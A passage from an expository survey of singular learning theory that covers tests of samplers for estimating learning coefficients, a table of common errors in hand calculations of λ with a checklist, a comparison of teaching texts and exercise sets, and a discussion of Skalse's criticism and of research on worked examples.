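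Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD to AdamSGLD partly because its failures are obvious. Above a certain step size, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest possible value, and the loss along the chain has large spikes. AdamSGLD deteriorates gradually, which is hard to notice without a reference value.

### Beyond deep linear networks

Theory does not guarantee that these samplers converge on such models. Existing convergence proofs for SGLD generally require the gradient of the log-density to grow no faster than linearly with distance. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever N is at least 2. They cite earlier results showing that Langevin dynamics with exact gradients and a fixed step size can diverge in this situation. A proof for bounded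 parameter spaces wouldn't apply either, since these experiments don't confine the chains to a bounded region. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open problem to explain which region a chain explores in practice.

A good result on the benchmark is therefore evidence about one sampler, run with particular settings on this family of models. These networks are only mildly singular, so a sampler could be accurate at all of these points and still misestimate the learning coefficient of a model with a cusp or an unusually flat direction.

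Researchers have had to use weaker checks for large nonlinear networks. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of twenty units. On datasets of 100 to 100,000 observations, the two samplers gave nearly the same estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the large datasets. This suggests SGLD's small batches do little harm to the estimates. But both chains started at the same parameter and used the same step size, so both could have missed the same slow directions.

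Furman and Lau also multiplied the weights of one ReLU layer by a constant and divided those of the next by the same constant, which leaves the network's function and its λ unchanged. The estimates stayed the same as this constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but Furman and Lau had set each layer's step size by hand to compensate. With matching step sizes, the chain on the rescaled network is a rescaled copy of the original chain, except for the effect of γ, so the test could hardly have failed.

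Hitchcock and Hoogland compared SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on individual attention heads of a small language model, where no exact value is available. RMSPropSGLD's estimates over training varied less with step size, and its loss had fewer spikes. That makes it easier to use, but consistent estimates can share a bias, as the high estimates at generic parameters show.

Samplers can already be tested on small nonlinear networks, such as the polynomial networks on which Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues' sampler gave estimates that were too low. Small tanh networks would provide another test. If the true network has one unit and the model has two, a sampler should return 5/4 where both model units duplicate the true one and 3/2 where one of them is switched off. Furman and Lau write that accuracy on nonlinear networks can't be checked until mathematicians derive more exact values, which is true of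 deep networks.

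## Common errors in hand calculations

A wrong method for finding λ often gives the right answer on easy losses. For example, half the rank of the Hessian equals λ for every regular model. The table lists common errors, each with an example that exposes it.

Nobody appears to have surveyed how often learners make these errors, so the last column gives the kind of evidence for each error. "Published error" means a paper or comment thread contains a wrong value or formula of this kind. "Warning" means a writer cautions against the error or works through an example of it. "Mathematics only" means the error would produce the wrong value shown, but no documented case has turned up.

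| Error | Example | Wrong | Right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking half the rank of the Hessian | K = a²b² | 0 | 1/2 | Warning |
| Taking half the codimension of the set of true parameters | K = w⁶ | 1/2 | 1/6 | Warning |
| Dropping the Jacobian | K = (b² − a³)² | 1/12 | 5/12 | Mathematics only |
| Missing a chart or region | Factor analysis: three variables, two factors, one true factor | 7/2 | 3 | Published error |
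| Using only a typical true parameter | K = (b² − a³)² | 1/2 | 5/12 | Warning |
| Reporting an ideal's threshold as λ | K = w² | 1 | 1/2 | Published error |
| Using a complex threshold | K = x² + y² + z² | 1 | 3/2 | Warning |
| Ignoring a prior that vanishes | K = w², density proportional to \|w\| | 1/2 | 1 | Warning |
| Ignoring the edge of the parameter space | K = x²y⁴ with 0 ≤ x ≤ y | 1/4 | 1/3 | Warning |
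| Using m = 1 when m = 2 | Penalty for K = a²b², a million observations | 6.9 | 4.3 | Published error |
| Reversing the sign of the log log n term | The same penalty | 9.5 | 4.3 | Mathematics only |

### Counting directions

The most familiar mistake is to take half the number of parameters as the learning coefficient. For the table of 132 patients, Lin shows that the BIC, "erroneously applied" with all nine parameters, gives a coefficient of 9/2. The mixture can only produce tables of rank at most two. These form a seven-dimensional set, and the correct coefficient at the distribution Lin uses is half that dimension, 7/2.

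The rank of the Hessian counts the directions in which K has nonzero curvature at the minimum. Half this rank equals λ when K is quadratic, but not when K = a²b². All second derivatives of a²b² are zero at the origin, so half the rank is 0. *DSLT 1* works through a loss with this problem and calls the conclusion that the model has no effective dimensions "ridiculous". A result of 0 is easy to reject because λ is always positive. The error is harder to notice when the rank is not 0, as with w₁² + w₂⁴, where half the rank is 1/2 but λ is 3/4.

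Taking half the codimension of the set of true parameters can overestimate the learning coefficient. For K(w) = w⁶, that set is a single point on a line, so half its codimension is 1/2, three times the correct value of 1/6. In the comments on *DSLT 1*, a reply to a reader warns against judging a singularity by the shape of the zero set. The reply compares xy with x²y², which vanish on the same two lines but have thresholds of 1 and 1/2. The function xy can't be a K because it takes negative values, but a²b² and a⁴b⁴ also share a zero set and have different learning coefficients, λ = 1/2 and λ = 1/4.

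Together the two wrong methods make a useful test. At a true parameter in the interior, with a positive prior,

half the rank of the Hessian ≤ λ ≤ half the codimension.

The local λ lies between half the rank of the Hessian and half the codimension of the zero set, so if these bounds agree, they give λ. For both a²b² and w⁶ at the origin, the bounds are 0 and 1/2. λ equals the upper bound for a²b², but it is 1/6 for w⁶.

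### The Jacobian

In the chart that determines the cusp's learning coefficient, K vanishes to order 12 and the Jacobian to order 4, so λ = (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. Leaving out the Jacobian would wrongly give 1/12.

The lowest-degree terms of K provide a quick check. If they have degree N at an interior true parameter, d is the number of parameters and the prior is positive, then

1/N ≤ λ ≤ d/N.

The upper bound holds because K is at most a constant times the N-th power of the distance from the true parameter. The region K ≤ ε therefore contains a ball with radius proportional to ε^(1/N) and volume proportional to ε^(d/N). The lower bound uses a direction in which the terms of degree N do not cancel. On every nearby line in that direction, the N-th derivative of K is bounded away from zero, so the part of the line where K ≤ ε has length at most a constant times ε^(1/N).

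The lowest-degree term of the cusp loss is b⁴, so its λ lies between 1/4 and 1/2. This rules out 1/12.

The same kind of substitution can also be checked on a regular loss. A reader of *DSLT 1* asked which change of variables would bring w₁² + w₂² to normal crossing form. The ordinary blow-up w₁ = u, w₂ = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with Jacobian u. Someone who drops the Jacobian gets a learning coefficient of 1/2 instead of 1, the known value for two regular parameters.

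Dropping a Jacobian is safe when it is nonzero at the true parameters. Drton and colleagues do this in their one-factor model, where a substitution has Jacobian 1/|ℓ₂| and the loading ℓ₂ can't be zero at a true parameter. But they keep the Jacobian when they replace a variable ψ by s². If K = ψ², then K becomes s⁴ and the Jacobian is proportional to s, so λ = (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Omitting the Jacobian would give 1/4.

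### Missing charts, regions and points

The substitution ψ = s² can also cause errors because it covers only nonnegative values of ψ. Leaving out part of a neighbourhood can only raise the coefficient or leave it unchanged. For K = ψ² the coefficient is unchanged, because the negative half contributes the same exponent. In factor analysis the two sides differ, which causes the gap in the general proof by Drton and colleagues.

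As a result, their main theorem gives learning coefficients that are too high in some cases. For a model with two factors when the truth has one, it gives 7/2 for three variables and 9/4 for two, while a later corollary in the paper gives 3 and 3/2.

Checking a single true parameter shows which value is right. A covariance matrix for three variables has six free entries. At a true parameter where the spare factor's loadings are zero, the three noise variances and the true factor's three loadings can change all six entries independently, so the local coefficient is 6/2 = 3. The global coefficient can't be larger than 3, which rules out 7/2.

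Another easy mistake is to stop after one chart. In their definition, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues take the smallest candidate over the coordinates u₁, …, uₙ and then over the true parameters, but they don't mention that several charts may lie over one point. A reader who followed the definition literally could stop at the cusp's first finished chart and report 1/2.

A chart can be skipped when a symmetry of the loss maps that chart to one already checked. Drton and colleagues use this argument when the true covariance matrix is diagonal, because relabelling the variables and factors exchanges the charts. The cusp loss has no such symmetry between a and b.

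Within a chart, the origin is not the only point to check. For (x² − y²)², setting y = xv gives

x⁴(1 − v²)², with Jacobian x.

At v = 0 only the factor x gives a candidate, 1/2, so m appears to be 1. At v = 1 and v = −1 a second factor vanishes and also gives 1/2, so m is 2.

A complete resolution at one true parameter may not give the global learning coefficient. In the cusp model, the local coefficient is 1/2 at every true parameter except the origin, where it is 5/12, the global value. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* states that finding λ requires the local values at all true parameters. Kurumadani presents the formula for smooth points as an upper bound for the same reason.

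As a precaution, it helps to find the true parameters where the Fisher matrix drops rank and check them first. If some remain unchecked, the result should be written as λ ≤ 1/2, not λ = 1/2.

Lau and colleagues made the reverse mistake in their test on deep linear networks, where they compared estimates of local coefficients with global reference values. Hitchcock and Hoogland later corrected this.

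### Factors of two

For K = w², the ideal's threshold is 1, which is twice λ. Drton and colleagues' introduction describes real log canonical thresholds as "aka learning coefficients", but their theorem correctly sets the ideal's threshold to twice the learning coefficient. For a one-factor model of four variables when the true distribution has no factors, the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix contribute 2 to the threshold and the noise variances contribute 4, so the threshold is 6 and λ = 3.

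The model has eight parameters, so λ can't exceed d/2 = 4, and an answer of 6 is obviously wrong. This bound doesn't catch every error. The cusp's ideal has threshold 5/6, which is below d/2 = 1 but above half the codimension. The generator w³ has threshold 1/3, which is below both bounds even though λ is 1/6. A more reliable test is to apply the same formula to K = w², which should give 1/2.

The comments on *DSLT 1* contain a documented case. The post had a formula for recovering the effective number of parameters from the volume V(ε). A reader found that a factor of 2 was missing, and the author agreed and posted this correction:

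λ = 2 lim log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a, as ε goes to zero.

For K = w², V(ε) is proportional to √ε, so the right-hand side is 1, which is the effective number of parameters, 2λ. The learning coefficient λ is the same limit without the factor of 2, so it is 1/2.

Signs can also differ between conventions. In a 2008 paper, Aoyagi first writes the threshold for reduced-rank regression as a maximum of negative numbers, which is the largest pole, −λ, but the list of cases directly below gives the positive values, λ. A negative λ indicates that the two conventions have been mixed up.

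### Real and complex thresholds

The real and complex thresholds of a function K both measure how negative a power of K can be before its integral near a point diverges. Aoyagi defines the real threshold as the largest s for which K^(−s′) has a finite integral near the point for every s′ < s. The complex threshold uses the same condition with |K|^(−2s′), integrated over complex values of the parameters.

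For K = x² + y² + z² and real parameters, a blow-up of the origin gave λ = 3/2.

With complex parameters, K is also zero away from the origin, for example at (1, i, 0) and all its multiples. Near such a point, K can serve as one complex coordinate. If its absolute value is ρ, the area element contributes a factor of ρ, and the integral of ρ^(1 − 2s′) is finite only when s′ < 1. Every analytic function that vanishes at a point without being identically zero has nearby complex zeros that impose the same limit, so its complex threshold is at most 1. Aoyagi's 2008 paper says that complex thresholds "are less than 1", but the function x has a complex threshold of exactly 1.

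*On real log canonical thresholds* (2007) calls a function ordinary if its real zero set has codimension 1 and exceptional otherwise. The sum of the p-th powers of d variables, with p even, is exceptional when d is at least 2, because its only real zero is the origin. One blow-up gives a real threshold of d/p, while the complex threshold is the smaller of 1 and d/p. For x² + y² + z², the real threshold is therefore 3/2 and the complex threshold is 1, but for x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ both are 3/4.

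The real and complex thresholds can differ even when both are below 1. For (x² + y² + z²)², the real threshold is 3/4 and the complex one is 1/2. The multiplicity m can also differ when the thresholds agree. For x² + y², both thresholds are 1, but m is 1 over the real numbers and 2 over the complex numbers, where the polynomial factors into a product of two coordinates, (x + iy)(x − iy).

Jaudon notes that a resolution can be used to compute both the real and the complex thresholds. The real threshold uses only the surfaces that contain real points, so it is never smaller than the complex one. Software written for the complex case therefore gives a lower bound on λ.

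Applying such software to the ideal instead of K sometimes improves the bound. The ideal generated by x, y and z has complex threshold 3, and half of that is the correct λ, 3/2. But for the ideal generated by the single function x² + y² + z², half the complex threshold is 1/2, while λ is 3/4.

### Priors and edges

A prior density proportional to |w| doubles the λ of K = w² from 1/2 to 1.

The prior can affect the learning coefficient if it is zero at the true parameter, so the common condition that its support include that parameter is too weak. For example, the support of the density |w| includes 0, but the density is zero there. Aoyagi requires the prior to be nonzero at the point. Watanabe, in an early conference paper, also treats positive priors separately from Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at singularities.

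A vanishing prior can also change m without changing λ. For K = a²b² on a square centred at the origin, a prior density proportional to |a − b| gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1, while a uniform prior gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Near the a-axis, the region |ab| ≤ √ε has width proportional to √ε/|a|, and the density is roughly proportional to |a|. Their product does not depend on a, so integrating along the axis gives a multiple of √ε without the logarithmic factor that a uniform prior produces.

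The edge of the parameter space can have an equally large effect. Let the mean of a normal distribution be a + b, with true mean 0. If a and b can have either sign, λ = 1/2. If both must be non-negative, they can't cancel, and the region a + b ≤ √ε is a triangle of area ε/2, so λ = 1.

Lin's example uses the function xy² near the origin of a wedge. In the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y ≤ δ, the zeta function, in Lin's sign convention, is

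δ^(2−3z) / [(1 − z)(2 − 3z)],

and its smallest pole is 2/3. In the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x ≤ δ, the factor 1 − z becomes 1 − 2z, and the smallest pole is 1/2. The pole at 1/2 comes from the line y = 0, which runs along the edge of the second wedge but touches the first only at its corner. For the loss K = x²y⁴, the square of Lin's function, the learning coefficients are half as large, 1/3 and 1/4.

Lin points out that this can matter in model selection, because the parameter space of a simple model often lies on the boundary of a larger model's. Normal mixtures are one example, since their weights can't be negative.

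If an edge of the parameter space appears to lower λ, the calculation is wrong, because removing part of the space can't increase the volume. But an edge or a vanishing prior can raise λ above the upper bounds that hold for interior points and positive priors. For example, the prior density |w| gives λ = 1, which is greater than d/2 = 1/2.

### The multiplicity

For K = a²b² and a million observations, using m = 1 instead of the correct m = 2 raises the penalty from 4.3 to 6.9, ignoring bounded terms. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's printed formula omits a final + 1, so it gives m = 1 for the regression with slope ab.

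Reversing the sign of the log log n term gives 9.5. This mistake is easy to make when copying from several papers, because Lin expands the log marginal likelihood, which contains +(m − 1) log log n, while Graziani and Drton et al. expand its negative, the free energy. The sign can be checked by noting that when m is larger, more parameters are nearly true. These raise the marginal likelihood, so the term must lower the free energy.

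The multiplicity also affects prediction. If the expected prediction error has an asymptotic expansion, Aoyagi's 2008 paper gives it as

λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n).

In the same example, the second term lowers the error from 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, a reduction of 14%.

### A checklist

1. Write down the model, the true distribution, the prior and the parameter space. Check that the prior is positive at the true parameters and that none lies on an edge. Steps 2 and 3 assume both.
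2. Compare half the rank of the Hessian with half the codimension of the set of true parameters. If they agree, that is the local λ.
3. Find the degree N of the lowest-degree terms of K, and check that λ lies between 1/N and d/N.
4. Write the Jacobian beside K after every substitution, and check that the substitutions together cover the whole neighbourhood.
5. Check every chart unless a symmetry makes it a copy of another, and look for factors that vanish away from the chart's origin.
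6. Repeat the calculation at the true parameters where the Fisher matrix loses rank. If any remain unchecked, report an upper bound.
7. Test the convention on K = w², which should give 1/2, and on x² + y² + z², which should give 3/2.
8. Report m with λ, and make sure that a larger m lowers the free energy.
9. Compare the answer with a numerical estimate, allowing for the bias that a logarithm causes.

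## How exercise sets use these examples

Teaching texts on singular learning theory use the same few losses: w², the monomial a²b², higher powers such as w⁶, and sometimes the cusp. The texts differ in which definition of λ students use and in how soon a real statistical model appears.

Watanabe's 2009 book is the standard reference. The later texts compared here are Lin's 2013 slides, Liam Carroll's 2023 series *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, Pepin Lehalleur's 2024 slides and Zach Furman's 2024 problem set, *Singular learning theory: exercises*.

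| Text | Models and losses | How λ is found | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin's slides | Mixture of two coins, cusp, table of 132 patients | Laplace integral, then Newton polyhedra | Worked blow-ups, neural networks |
| Carroll's series | w², w⁴, a²b², then two-layer ReLU networks | Volume, then the monomial rule | Worked blow-ups |
| Pepin Lehalleur's slides | Sums of squares, monomials, cusp | Volume, zeta function and Laplace integral side by side | Derivations for the harder losses |
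| Furman's set | Normal models, monomials, two-layer linear network | Volume | Blow-ups, Newton polyhedra, tanh networks, mixtures |

### Different routes to λ

Watanabe's book defines λ as a pole of the zeta function and derives the volume law later. Carroll reverses this order in the first main post, *DSLT 1*, because the volume is easier to picture. That post contrasts w₁², where we can delete the unused second parameter, with w₁²w₂², where we can't delete either one.

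Lin starts from an integral. The mixture of two coins leads to

Z(N) = ∫ (1 − x²y²)^(N/2) dx dy over the unit square,

and Lin asks whether a change of coordinates could turn it into a Gaussian integral. It can't, because the matrix of second derivatives is zero at the origin. Two short exercises then use Newton polyhedra to recover the BIC for a regular model and the N^(−1/2) log N behaviour of Z(N).

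The slides also list further terms of Z(N), and these contain a mistake. They include terms in 1/N, but the exact integral has none. Its first two terms are

Z(N) ≈ √(π/8) N^(−1/2) (log N + log 2 + γ),

where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. At N = 100 this gives 0.368, and the exact value is 0.367. The leading term alone gives 0.289, so a student who checks the asymptotic formula numerically needs the second term.

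Pepin Lehalleur works out the sum of squares by all three definitions, so students can see that the definitions agree. For monomials, the slides leave the volume as an exercise and the Laplace integral as a "harder exercise". Two of the later examples have misprints. For x²y²(x + y)² the slides give m = 3, perhaps because three lines cross at the origin. But m should be 1, because the blow-up of the origin gives 1/3 as a candidate for λ, which is smaller than the 1/2 from each line. For a loss that grows quadratically away from a smooth set of true parameters, the slides give λ as half the set's dimension, but it should be half the codimension.

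### The 19 problems

Furman starts with a normal distribution with mean μ, then replaces the mean with μ³. Students find λ for both models by comparing the volumes V(aε) and V(ε) as ε goes to zero. The cubic model is singular even though it has no redundant parameter. In a later problem, students drop the redundant direction from the model with mean a + b and explain why the same strategy fails for the cubic model.

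The problems then move to monomials, a two-layer linear network, and a normal model whose two true parameters have different local coefficients. For the linear network, students simplify Aoyagi and Watanabe's 2005 formula for the case where every layer has width n. This gives λ = (n + r)(3n − r)/8, plus 1/8 if n + r is odd, where r is the true rank. Students see how λ depends on r, but they don't derive the general formula.

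Another problem concerns phase transitions, where the posterior moves from one region of parameter space to another as data accumulate. The first region has free energy 0.3n + 20 log n and the second has 0.5n + 2 log n. The second region fits worse but has a much smaller λ, and it dominates until n is about 570. Furman gives these formulas without deriving them from a model, so the problem illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show that any actual network makes such a switch.

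Furman stars six problems as essential: the first three, two on plotting and sampling, and the linear network. A student who does only these never calculates the multiplicity m, which is an exercise in the unstarred monomial problem. Several problems involve computing volumes and free energies numerically, and one involves deriving the sampling estimator of λ, but none involves running a sampler and comparing its estimate with an exact value.

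Two parts of problem 16 ask for proofs of false statements:

- The first says that the Hessian of the empirical loss equals the empirical Fisher matrix at the true parameter. For n observations from a normal distribution with mean μ, the Hessian is n, while the empirical Fisher information is the sum of (xᵢ − μ)². The two agree only on average.
- The second says that a direction in which the Fisher matrix vanishes is also flat for the Hessian of the loss, even when the parameter is not a true one. With mean w² and one observation x, the Fisher information at w = 0 is zero, but the second derivative of the loss there is −2x.

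The question in Problem 18 is whether the inverse temperature β still needs a special value when we estimate λ directly. The approximate free energy formula in the problem can also mislead readers into thinking that any β will do, because it leaves out a random term that disappears only if β goes to zero as n grows.

### Where to practise blow-ups

The volume method works for Furman's examples because their regions are easy to integrate over. It gives no general procedure for a loss such as a²(a² + b²), so a student can finish all 19 problems and still not know how to find λ for a new model. *DSLT 1* states Hironaka's theorem and refers readers to Watanabe's book for more.

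Two papers from 2026 contain worked blow-ups that could fill this gap. *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities* works through several plane curves, including the cusp x² = y³, and distinguishes two meanings of "resolution". One blow-up makes the cusp smooth, but it takes three to reach normal crossing form.

The other example is (x² + y²)z², from an appendix to *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026). It makes a good first exercise because students can check the answer, λ = 1/2, with the product rule. The paper refers readers to chapters 2 and 3 of Watanabe's book for more examples.

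Lecture courses can cover the harder material more slowly. *singular learning theory 2026* (Windisch, 2026) lists thirteen weekly sessions at KU Leuven. Resolution of singularities comes fourth, before thresholds and the free energy formula, and explicit values for special models come last. For self-study, the front page of an undated online text, *Singular learning theory*, describes solutions to the exercises in Watanabe's books.

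### Whether toy losses give a false picture

Exercises use losses such as a²b² and the cusp because their learning coefficients can be worked out by hand. These two-parameter losses may not resemble the loss of a neural network with millions of parameters, so someone who learns the theory from them may come to believe things about neural networks that nobody has shown.

Joar Skalse makes a related objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Introductions to the theory often suggest that a small λ means a simple function, and that this explains why neural networks generalise well. Skalse's counterexample fits a polynomial of degree 4 to the single data point (1, 1). The polynomial has 15 parameters, and the coefficient of xʲ is a product of j + 1 of them. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the smallest λ of the polynomials that fit, because so many changes to the parameters don't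 change the function. A learner that favours small λ would then prefer a needlessly complicated function.

The example doesn't work as described. If the inputs vary enough to identify all five coefficients, λ = 5/2 for every true polynomial, because each coefficient has its own parameters and contributes 1/2 whether or not its true value is zero. The multiplicity is then 11 if the truth is the constant 1 and 7 if it is x⁴, which slightly favours the constant. If the only input is x = 1, K depends only on the sum of the coefficients, and λ = 1/2 at every parameter that fits.

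Skalse's general point still holds, because other models do have the property. For example, in the one-parameter regression that mixes the identity function with a random lookup table, the identity has the larger λ. The mathematician Daniel Murfet, replying to Skalse, didn't calculate λ for the polynomial but granted that such models exist. Murfet also thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do.

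Skalse also doubts that the points where valleys of low loss cross will dominate the posterior in practice, since this result assumes an analytic loss and unlimited data. The loss a²b² shows how much the assumption of unlimited data matters. The small square where |a| and |b| are at most 0.1 contains 18% of the region K ≤ ε at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 55% at 10⁻⁸, but its share doesn't reach 90% until ε is about 10⁻³⁹. The loss |ab| is not analytic but has regions of exactly the same shapes, so analyticity makes no difference here.

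We can answer the objection that these examples are artificial by building a model that has the chosen loss. A footnote in *DSLT 1* points this out for regression. If K is half a sum of squares of functions, we can use those functions as the slopes on uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and set the true slopes to zero.

This covers every loss in the table, though not every non-negative polynomial. The polynomial

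x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + z⁶ − 3x²y²z²

is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares. The lowest-degree part of K at a true parameter always is one, when the log-likelihood ratio is analytic with finite mean square, so no such model has this polynomial as its K.

Constructing a model proves that a loss is possible but doesn't show that it is common. The regression with slope b² − a³, for example, was built only to produce a cusp. Tanh and linear networks are less contrived, since people studied them before anyone wanted to know their λ. *Singular Information Geometry* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2021) uses the function a tanh(bx) as the simplest three-layer network, and its K is comparable to a²b². So the crossing valleys of a²b² do occur in a network, although a very small one.

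Carroll defends small cases as a starting point for work on deeper networks, calling this "the natural way of doing good mathematics". Carroll's talks, described on the page *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, pair toy losses with two-layer ReLU networks. In the discussion of Skalse's post, Carroll called the polynomial "quite pathological" and expected λ to correlate reasonably well with simplicity in practice. Skalse agreed on both points but said the correlation is an extra assumption about neural networks, not a consequence of the theory.

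Skalse is right about that. A toy loss can refute a general rule, such as that λ equals half the rank of the Hessian, because one counterexample is enough. It doesn't show how often a large network has a quartic direction or whether its simplest functions have the smallest λ. The linear and tanh cases are stronger evidence, but most of their exact values assume that a smaller network could represent the true function. Only estimates exist for the image and language models that Lau and colleagues studied.

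### Evidence on learning from worked examples

Furman wrote the problem set after finding examples easier to learn from than general theorems. Research on mathematics teaching gives this some support, but mainly for examples that come with solutions.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies of students from elementary school to university. Students who studied worked examples scored on average 0.48 standard deviations higher than comparison students. If scores are normally distributed, the average student who studied worked examples scored higher than about 68% of the comparison group.

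Correct examples alone had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mix of the two, so a list of common errors may help more after a student has followed several correct calculations than before. Prompts to explain the steps, which teachers often add, were associated with smaller effects.

The average covers very different students and topics, and some of the studies were not randomised. It also gives little information about advanced learners. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga et al., 2003) reviewed experiments in which detailed guidance helped beginners but lost its advantage, or even did harm, as learners gained experience. A mathematician new to statistics and a programmer new to algebraic geometry might need different amounts of help with the same blow-up.

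Furman's set has hints but no printed solutions, so it offers problem-solving practice rather than worked examples in the sense of these studies. No study has measured whether worked examples, or any of these exercise sets, help people learn singular learning theory. A simple trial could give one group a solved blow-up of the cusp and another group the same problem without the solution, then test both on a loss that neither has seen.
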